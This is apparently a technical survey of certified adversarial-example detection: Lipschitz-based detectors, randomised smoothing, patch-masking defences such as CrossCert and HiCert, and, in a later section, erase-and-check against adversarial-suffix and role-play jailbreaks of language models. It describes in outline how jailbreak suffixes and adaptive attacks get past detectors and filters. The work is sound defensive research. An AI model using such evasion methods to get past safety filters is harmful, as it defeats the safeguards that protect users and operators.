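For an ordinary network, the provable Lipschitz constant is usually too large to be useful. The standard calculation multiplies together the maximum stretch factors of all the layers. If each of 16 layers could stretch its input by a factor of three, the product would be about 43 million, and the detector would reject every input.

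Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L separately for each input. Their simpler detector runs its own attack of up to ten steps within ε of the input, stopping if the label changes. Let q be the margin of the predicted label before this attack and q′ the margin of the same label afterwards, which is negative if another class now scores higher. The detector estimates L as L′ = (q − q′)/(cε). It then applies the inequality from the previous derivation, with L′ in place of L and q′ in place of the clean margin, and refuses the input if q + q′ ≤ cL′ε.

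But cL′ε is q − q′, so the condition reduces to q′ ≤ 0. The Lipschitz estimate cancels out, and the detector rejects an input exactly when its own attack changes the label.

Using an attack instead of the certifier still gives a reasonable detector, and the defence by Palumbo and colleagues refuses inputs after a similar search. However, if the search overlooks an existing label change, the detector can miss an adversarial input, whereas a failure of the certifier can cause a false alarm.

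The second detector also moves the input uphill, in the direction that increases its margin, and uses the point it reaches to estimate L. By the paper's formulas, it refuses everything that the first one refuses, provided the margin does increase, plus some inputs whose label the attack nearly changed. The two have similar results. These are the figures for the first detector, along with the share of images on which the strongest attack in the paper fooled the classifier:

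| Images and network | L2 budget | Attacks refused | Clean images refused | Images on which the attack fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.05 | 100% | 15.3% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.5% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.3 | 100% | 74.8% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.5 | 100% | 92.7% | 98.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 99.8% | 24.6% | 33.6% |
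| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 34.4% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8% | 54.8% | 70.3% |

The last two columns rise together, as expected if the detector rejects the images whose labels an attack can change. Making the classifier more robust therefore reduces false alarms. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, adversarial training cut the false alarm rate from 92.7% to 29.8%, while the detector still rejected 98.4% of attacks.

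The ImageNet results look better partly because the budgets are tiny for such large images. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 colour values. If the attacker has to submit an ordinary 8-bit image at that size, a budget of 0.1 lets them change at most 650 of those values by one brightness level each. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the second detector already refused 90.5% of clean images at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget of 8/255.

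### The adaptive test

Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade the detectors. In the underlying theory, attacks have small margins, so the attacker used 100 steps to search for a wrong label with the largest possible margin. On CIFAR-10, the detectors still refused every successful attack. On ImageNet, the first detector missed between 1.2% and 12.6% of the successful attacks, and the second missed between 0.4% and 2.8%.

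The paper emphasises a lower figure, the share of all images on which the attack both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. This was at most 2.8% for the first detector and 0.9% for the second. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but this figure is lower partly because the attack rarely fooled the classifier at small budgets.

A stronger test would target the defender's search directly. The first detector accepts an attacked image whenever its ten-step search fails to change the label, so the attacker should look for wrongly labelled images on which that search fails. A large margin makes this failure more likely, but seeking a large margin isn't the same as seeking the failure itself. The table suggests that such an attack could work. On ImageNet at ε = 1.0, the detector's search changed the label of 55% of clean images, while the stronger attack fooled the classifier on 70%.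 In terms of planted-example tests, the search would often miss an adversarial example that exists.

### What "certified" means for these detectors

The paper says that 62% to 83% of successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier are "formally certified" as well as refused. An attack counts as certified if the estimate L′ is at least

L* = (q(x̂) + q(x)) / (c · distance between x̂ and x).

L* is the smallest Lipschitz constant consistent with this attack. The paper proves that the first detector refuses the attack if L′ is at least L*. For the second detector, L* is computed from the uphill point instead of x̂, and the result also requires that the defender's own attack change the label.

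The proof is valid, but nobody can check its condition when an input arrives, because L* depends on the clean image x. The researchers could calculate L* only because they had made the attacks and kept the clean images. The condition also implies that the defender's attack changed the label, so it holds only for attacks that the first detector already refuses. Knowing that the condition held for 76% of one set of attacks doesn't rule out a missed attack on any new image.

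The certified share also depends on which attack the researchers run. For the first detector on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, the share was 63% against a standard attack and 3% against the adaptive one. A certificate that covers every attack within a budget would not vary with the attack.

Zhang and colleagues can raise the share by taking the largest of several estimates of L. Against the adaptive attack, this raised the share from 3% to 96.5%. But a larger estimate makes the detector reject more clean inputs, up to 7.3 percentage points more in their CIFAR-10 tests. An infinitely large estimate would "certify" every attack but make the detector reject every input.

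The paper separates fully certified detection from "conditionally certified" detection and from purely empirical protection. For ordinary classifiers, though, conditional certification is closer to a way of analysing test results than to a guarantee. Conditionally certified detectors therefore belong with the empirical ones, and their good results should get the same further testing.

### Randomised smoothing as a detector

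Randomised smoothing can certify robustness for large networks, but it requires many more computations. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that this label is provably stable within some L2 distance of the input if its probability under the noise is above one half. A higher probability gives a larger distance. With noise of standard deviation σ, the distance is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the distance is 0.32.

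This becomes a detector when the system rejects any input whose certified distance is below ε. The system must estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, smoothing caught only 53% of attacks but rejected 60% of clean images. The low detection rate probably doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the researchers attacked the original classifier, while the certificate applies to the majority vote. If the system returns the majority label for the inputs it accepts, many of the missed attacks may still get the correct label.

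The false alarms also depend on the settings. The researchers used 512 noisy copies with σ = 0.25. Even if all 512 copies get the same label, we can conclude only that p is above about 98.7%, at the usual confidence level of 99.9%. The certified distance therefore can't exceed about 0.55, and the detector has to refuse every input at larger budgets. This is consistent with the ImageNet results, where the detector refused 51% of clean images at ε = 0.5 and 100% at 0.6. (The paper also gives 68% at 0.4, which can't be right for the same images, since a larger budget can only add refusals.) More noise would extend the range but usually lowers accuracy.

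Smoothing also needs a classifier that is accurate on noisy images. When Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 classifier on noisy images, false alarms at ε = 0.1 fell from 60% to 21%. The other common solution is to put a denoiser in front of the classifier. Smoothing is still slow, taking 3.8 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 seconds for the two detectors that run their own attacks.

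### Guaranteeing few false alarms instead

*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020) introduced the Certifiable Taboo Trap, which trains a network to keep certain internal values within limits on clean images and, at run time, flags any input that breaks a limit. Zhang and colleagues describe its guarantee as the reverse of theirs because it limits false alarms on clean inputs but allows missed attacks. The 2020 paper claims that, under an assumption, the method can also guarantee the detection of attacks of certain L∞ sizes.

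A limit on false alarms suits a system where refusals are expensive and a missed attack does little harm.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with very small L2 attacks. The looser version of the Taboo Trap flagged 6.4% of clean images at every attack budget ε, because its limits don't depend on ε. It caught 24% of PGD attacks at ε = 0.01 and 70% at ε = 0.02. Zhang and colleagues' second detector caught every attack at both budgets, with false-alarm rates of 3% and 6% respectively. L2 attacks are not quite a fair test of the Taboo Trap's guarantee, which concerns L∞ attacks.

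### A verifier for network traffic

A verifier can also run before any input arrives. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2024) use one to protect tree ensembles that classify network traffic as an attack or as benign. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. An intruder can try to evade these classifiers by slightly changing features such as the duration of a connection or the number of packets.

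Their system, Iceman, uses VoTE, a verifier for tree ensembles. VoTE divides the inputs within the budget into boxes, each defined by a range for every feature. It works out which labels are possible in each box and splits any box that could contain more than one. It normally stops at the first box where the label is wrong, but Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani changed it to record every such box. Every input in a recorded box is provably a counterexample. Collecting the boxes around the training and validation data took 33 to 155 minutes for each of four datasets.

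At run time, Iceman checks which features of a new connection fall within the recorded ranges, weights each feature by its importance, and compares the total with a threshold. This step loses the guarantee because Iceman stores the ranges for each feature separately. Suppose one box covers durations of 0 to 1 and packet counts of 5 to 6, and another covers durations of 3 to 4 and packet counts of 8 to 9. A connection with a duration of 0.5 and a packet count of 8.5 matches a recorded range on both features but lies in neither box. An attack on new traffic can also fall outside every recorded range, because the boxes surround only the connections that VoTE analysed in advance.

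Iceman was at least 98% accurate on all four datasets, missed at most 1% of attacks, and had a false alarm rate of at most 4%. It also ran 5 to 115 times faster than a competing detector. But Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani generated the test attacks with VoTE and one other verifier, and aimed them at the tree ensembles, not at Iceman. They also tuned the threshold for the best detection performance in the experiments. The results show that the recorded ranges help to recognise this kind of attack, but the experiments did not test Iceman against an intruder who knows the ranges.

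Running VoTE on each new connection, and refusing those it can't certify, would restore the guarantee of Wong and Kolter's rule. It would be slower, and it would flag every harmless connection close to a decision boundary.

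## Can detection be certified when the attacker changes only part of the input?

A sticker on a road sign can completely change a few pixels of an image, but it doesn't affect the rest. A detector can exploit this by hiding each part of the image in turn, because one of the hidden parts must contain the whole sticker. Researchers have used this method to certify detection for about 70% of ImageNet photographs.

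### Few places, unlimited contents

In a 28 by 28 image, a 5 by 5 patch fits in 24 × 24 = 576 places, and its 25 greyscale pixels can take about 10⁶⁰ combinations of values. An L2 budget would have to be 5 to allow all of those combinations, but the fully certified margin rule of Zhang and colleagues already rejected 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 1.

If a detector hides the patch, however, its contents no longer matter. A proof then has to go through only the 576 places.

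### Hiding every place in turn

A mask covers a square of the image, for example with plain grey. The designer picks a set of masks so that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them. The classifier labels the full image and one masked copy for each mask. The detector accepts the image if all the labels agree and raises an alarm otherwise.

Take a 6 by 6 image and a patch of up to 2 by 2 pixels, which fits in 25 places. Larger masks need fewer runs of the classifier but hide more of the image:

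| Mask size | Masks needed | Share of the image under each mask |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 25 | 11% |
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 25% |
| 4 by 4 | 4 | 44% |

Suppose the designer uses the nine 3 by 3 masks, and the classifier labels a clean image and all nine masked copies "7". An attacker adds a patch that makes the classifier answer "1" whenever any of the patch is visible. At least one mask hides the patch completely. That masked copy is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier still labels it "7". The labels disagree, so the detector raises an alarm. The attacker can avoid the alarm only if all ten labels are "7", in which case the attack has failed.

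The proof fails if even one masked copy of the clean image gets a wrong label. Suppose hiding the top bar of the 7 makes the classifier label it "1". The attacker can put the patch under that mask and try to make the classifier label the full image and the other eight copies "1" as well. If this works, all ten labels agree and the detector misses the attack.

The guarantee therefore covers only clean images that pass this check. When the detector accepts a new input as a "1", the user learns only that the original image, with some region hidden, also gets the label "1". Wong and Kolter's rule of refusing any input a certifier can't verify is stronger in this respect, since it catches every attack within its budget on any image.

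### Minority Reports

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) uses extra masks to reduce false alarms. For 5 by 5 patches on MNIST, it slides a 7 by 7 mask across the image one pixel at a time, which gives 22 × 22 = 484 masked copies. The mask is two pixels wider than the patch, so a 3 by 3 block of neighbouring mask positions normally hides the patch completely.

The simplest version of the detector looks at all 20 × 20 = 400 such blocks. A block votes for a class if all nine of its copies get that label, and otherwise it abstains. The detector raises an alarm only if two blocks vote for different classes, so one isolated mistake on a clean image doesn't cause a false alarm. An image is certified if all 400 blocks vote for the correct class. Instead of requiring unanimity, the full version drops the lowest of a block's nine confidence scores and compares the average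 of the rest with a threshold.

The paper's guarantee, as described, covers only patches at least two pixels from the edge of the image. A patch in the corner is completely hidden by only one of the 484 masks, not nine, so no block is entirely free of the attacker's influence. Letting the masks hang over the edge would extend the guarantee to every patch position, but it would require 26 × 26 = 676 masked copies instead of 484.

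On CIFAR-10, one threshold gave 92.4% clean accuracy with 43.8% certified, and another gave 78.8% clean accuracy with 77.6% certified. Clean accuracy here counts a false alarm as an error. The defence was extremely ineffective unless the classifier was trained on masked images.

### Larger images

Running the classifier hundreds of times per image is slow. According to the CrossCert paper discussed below, Minority Reports would take almost a month on ImageNet.

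*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) reduces the computation by masking the classifier's internal features instead of the input pixels. Each feature in its network depends on a region of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a patch can affect only a limited block of features. If neighbouring features are eight pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide affects a block at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 features wide. The detector computes the features once and repeats only the quick final step for each mask. On CIFAR-10 this took about a hundredth of the computation of Minority Reports, with similar results (78.0% clean accuracy and 76.3% certified accuracy).

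On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchGuard++ reached 60.9% clean accuracy and 39.0% certified accuracy. A network that processes only small regions at a time loses a lot of useful information. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) instead used a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and can ignore those under a mask while relating all the others to one another.

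### Alarms that the attacker wants

*PatchCleanser* (2021) points out that an attacker can force Minority Reports to withhold a label every time. For example, a sticker that never causes a wrong label can still make a car return control to its driver at every stop sign.

PatchCleanser avoids refusals by recovering the correct label. It hides a second region in each masked copy and looks for a copy whose label stays the same under every second mask. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover patches, because their sizes violate the triangle inequality, but one experiment used the same masks for detection and recovery, so the two can be compared directly. Detection reached a certified accuracy of 74.3% on ImageNet, but only with more false alarms. At the same clean accuracy of about 84%, detection and recovery both had a certified accuracy of about 60%.

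*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) combines two recovery methods. The first is a version of PatchCleanser. The second cuts the image into pieces, labels each piece separately and takes a majority vote. If a patch can touch at most two pieces, it can change at most two votes, so a class that leads by more than four votes keeps its lead. CrossCert raises an alarm if the two methods disagree or if the first finds no stable label.

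If either method provably recovers the correct label, a wrong answer from the other causes a disagreement, so the detector catches the attack. If both provably recover it, no patch can change the label or trigger an alarm. This guarantee, which the paper calls an "unwavering" certificate, rules out missed attacks and false alarms on altered images, the two errors that Joosse asked a verifier to look for.

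The paper compares CrossCert with PatchCensor and with ViP, another masking detector built on a vision transformer:

| Certificate | ImageNet, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch |
|---|---|---|
| ViP, detection | 74.0% | 94.7% |
| PatchCensor, detection | 66.2% | 90.2% |
| CrossCert, detection | 63.2% | 91.6% |
| CrossCert, unwavering | 39.5% | 67.7% |

All three detectors have a clean accuracy of 82% to 83% on ImageNet and about 99% on CIFAR-10. These figures do not account for false alarms, so they are not comparable to the clean accuracies for Minority Reports, which do.

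### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figure, for a detector called HiCert. HiCert handles clean images for which the classifier mislabels some masked copies. To make all the masked copies agree on a wrong label, an attacker must place the patch under the mask of one of these mislabeled copies. The mask hides the patch, so the attack changes neither that copy nor the classifier's confidence in its label. If the confidence is below a threshold for every mislabeled copy, the detector can catch the attack by also rejecting any input that has a masked copy with confidence below the threshold.

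With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies 82.0% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, almost all of the 82.5% that the classifier labels correctly. But many clean images also have a masked copy with low confidence:

| Rule | Correctly labelled and certified | False alarms on correctly labelled images | Certified and accepted when clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels must agree | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
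| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

The last column shows the proven part of robust accuracy with detection, which requires the system to accept the clean image. HiCert does worse on this measure than the simple rule at every threshold in the table. A designer should probably choose HiCert only if a missed attack is far worse than a refusal.

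Some of the progress since 2021 also comes from better classifiers. In the HiCert paper, PatchGuard++'s confidence rule, applied to masked copies of each image with a modern vision transformer, certified 61.4% of ImageNet images, up from 39.0% in the original PatchGuard++ paper.

They also ran real patch attacks. In one comparison on ImageNet, the simple rule withstood the attack on 67.2% of images and HiCert on 94%. With a 2% patch on ImageNet, the attack succeeded on almost every image that the simple rule failed to certify. This goes against McCoyd and colleagues' suspicion that many images they could not certify were safe. On traffic signs, however, the attack succeeded on just over a quarter of the uncertified images.

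*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng et al., 2026) applies masking to robots that act on camera images. A robot's planned movements are never exactly the same for two masked copies of an image, so the system accepts differences within a tolerance set on attack-free runs. A movement that passes this test is provably close to one the robot would have planned with the patch hidden. The patch may move between images, as long as it always fits within a square of known size.

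### The size and number of patches

The designer has to fix a maximum patch size in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger patches. For a physical sticker, the guarantee therefore holds only beyond a minimum distance, since a sticker that covers 2% of the image from ten metres away covers about 8% from five metres. Larger patches need larger masks. As the patch grew from 1% to 3% of an ImageNet image, CrossCert's certified detection fell from 67.8% to 59.5%.

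One mask can't hide two patches that are far apart, so the detector has to try pairs of masks. With 36 masks there are 630 pairs. Recovering the label despite two patches takes four masks at a time, which makes 58,905 combinations.

The same problem arises when a system must certify an input that may already contain a patch. The proof must then allow for both the existing patch and a possible second one. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual masking certificate can never apply to a successfully attacked version of a certified image. Its method uses up to four masks at a time and applies different tests to clean and patched inputs. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image, it certifies the correct label for 35.1% of patched ImageNet images.

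### Erasing text

The same approach works when an attacker adds text to a harmful request so that a language model will answer it. Automated attacks can find a meaningless string of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that does this when added to the end of a prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of that length, but the added text can start in only a few places.

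*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called erase-and-check. It runs a safety filter, a program that labels text as harmful or safe, on the full prompt. It then erases the last token, the last two, and so on up to the last d, and runs the filter on what remains each time. If the filter labels any version harmful, the system refuses the prompt. If an attacker added at most d tokens to the end, one of these versions is the original request, so the system refuses the attacked prompt whenever the filter labels the original harmful.

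Masking an image patch leaves the picture incomplete because the patch overwrote what was underneath, but erasing text added to a prompt restores the original. Erase-and-check's certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. That rate was 92% with Llama 2, a general language model, as the filter, and 100% with DistilBERT, a smaller model trained for the task. The DistilBERT test used only 120 harmful prompts, so the model's true miss rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 2.5%.

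The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, including the attacker's, the filter has to run this many times:

| What the attacker may add | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens in separate places | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 tokens in separate places | More than 10²⁰ |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, protecting against a single block of up to 20 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while protecting against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

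Each run of the filter also adds another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe texts, independently on each run, 21 runs would flag about 2% of safe prompts and 1,811 runs about 84%. Real errors are less independent because the erased versions of a prompt are so similar. For text added at the end, the system accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the added block could be anywhere, while DistilBERT, which had been trained on erased versions of safe prompts, still accepted 98.3%.

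Kumar and colleagues also ran the filter on a random 30% of the erased versions. This caught more than 90% of attacks but gives no guarantee. They aimed the attacks at the filter rather than the complete procedure, so an adaptive attack might evade detection more often.

The guarantee does not cover a request that the attacker rewrites from scratch. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested erase-and-check on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Erasing up to half of the prompt, 198 tokens on average, made no difference because the harm came from the wording as a whole. Such a prompt counts as a new original, so the system is certain to refuse it only if the filter recognises it. Better filters would therefore help more than erasing more tokens.

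### Enumeration compared with a solver

A solver reasons about the network's weights to prove that a detector misses no attack. Enumeration instead treats the network as a black box, masking each place the attacker might have changed in turn and running the network once per mask. Huang and colleagues call this "exhaustive testing". The tests are exhaustive only because one of the masks hides everything the attacker changed, which no mask can do when the attacker slightly changes every pixel.

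Enumeration therefore works on networks that are far too large for a solver. The vision transformer that CrossCert used has 86.6 million parameters, while the networks in the 2026 verification competition had about 70,000. Enumeration also avoids the mismatch between real-number and floating-point arithmetic, because it runs the deployed program. However, the program must give the same answer every time it receives the same masked copy, and Szász and colleagues showed that the answer can change with the batch size.

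Solvers can also handle patches, but so far only in a more limited form. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate solver run for each position by making the patch's position one of the unknowns. The method divides the image into blocks and lets the attacker change a fixed number of them. Its fastest accurate version replaces the choice of blocks with a limit on the total change across all blocks. This version verified 91% of samples on an adversarially trained digit classifier, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. However, it verifies a classifier without a detector, and it limits how much the pixels inside the patch can change, a limit that would not apply to a real sticker.

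A solver can still return a counterexample, whereas enumeration shows only where an attack might work when a masking check fails. A solver can also test finished detectors of other designs, such as the nine that Joosse studied, while the masking proof works only for detectors built around masks.
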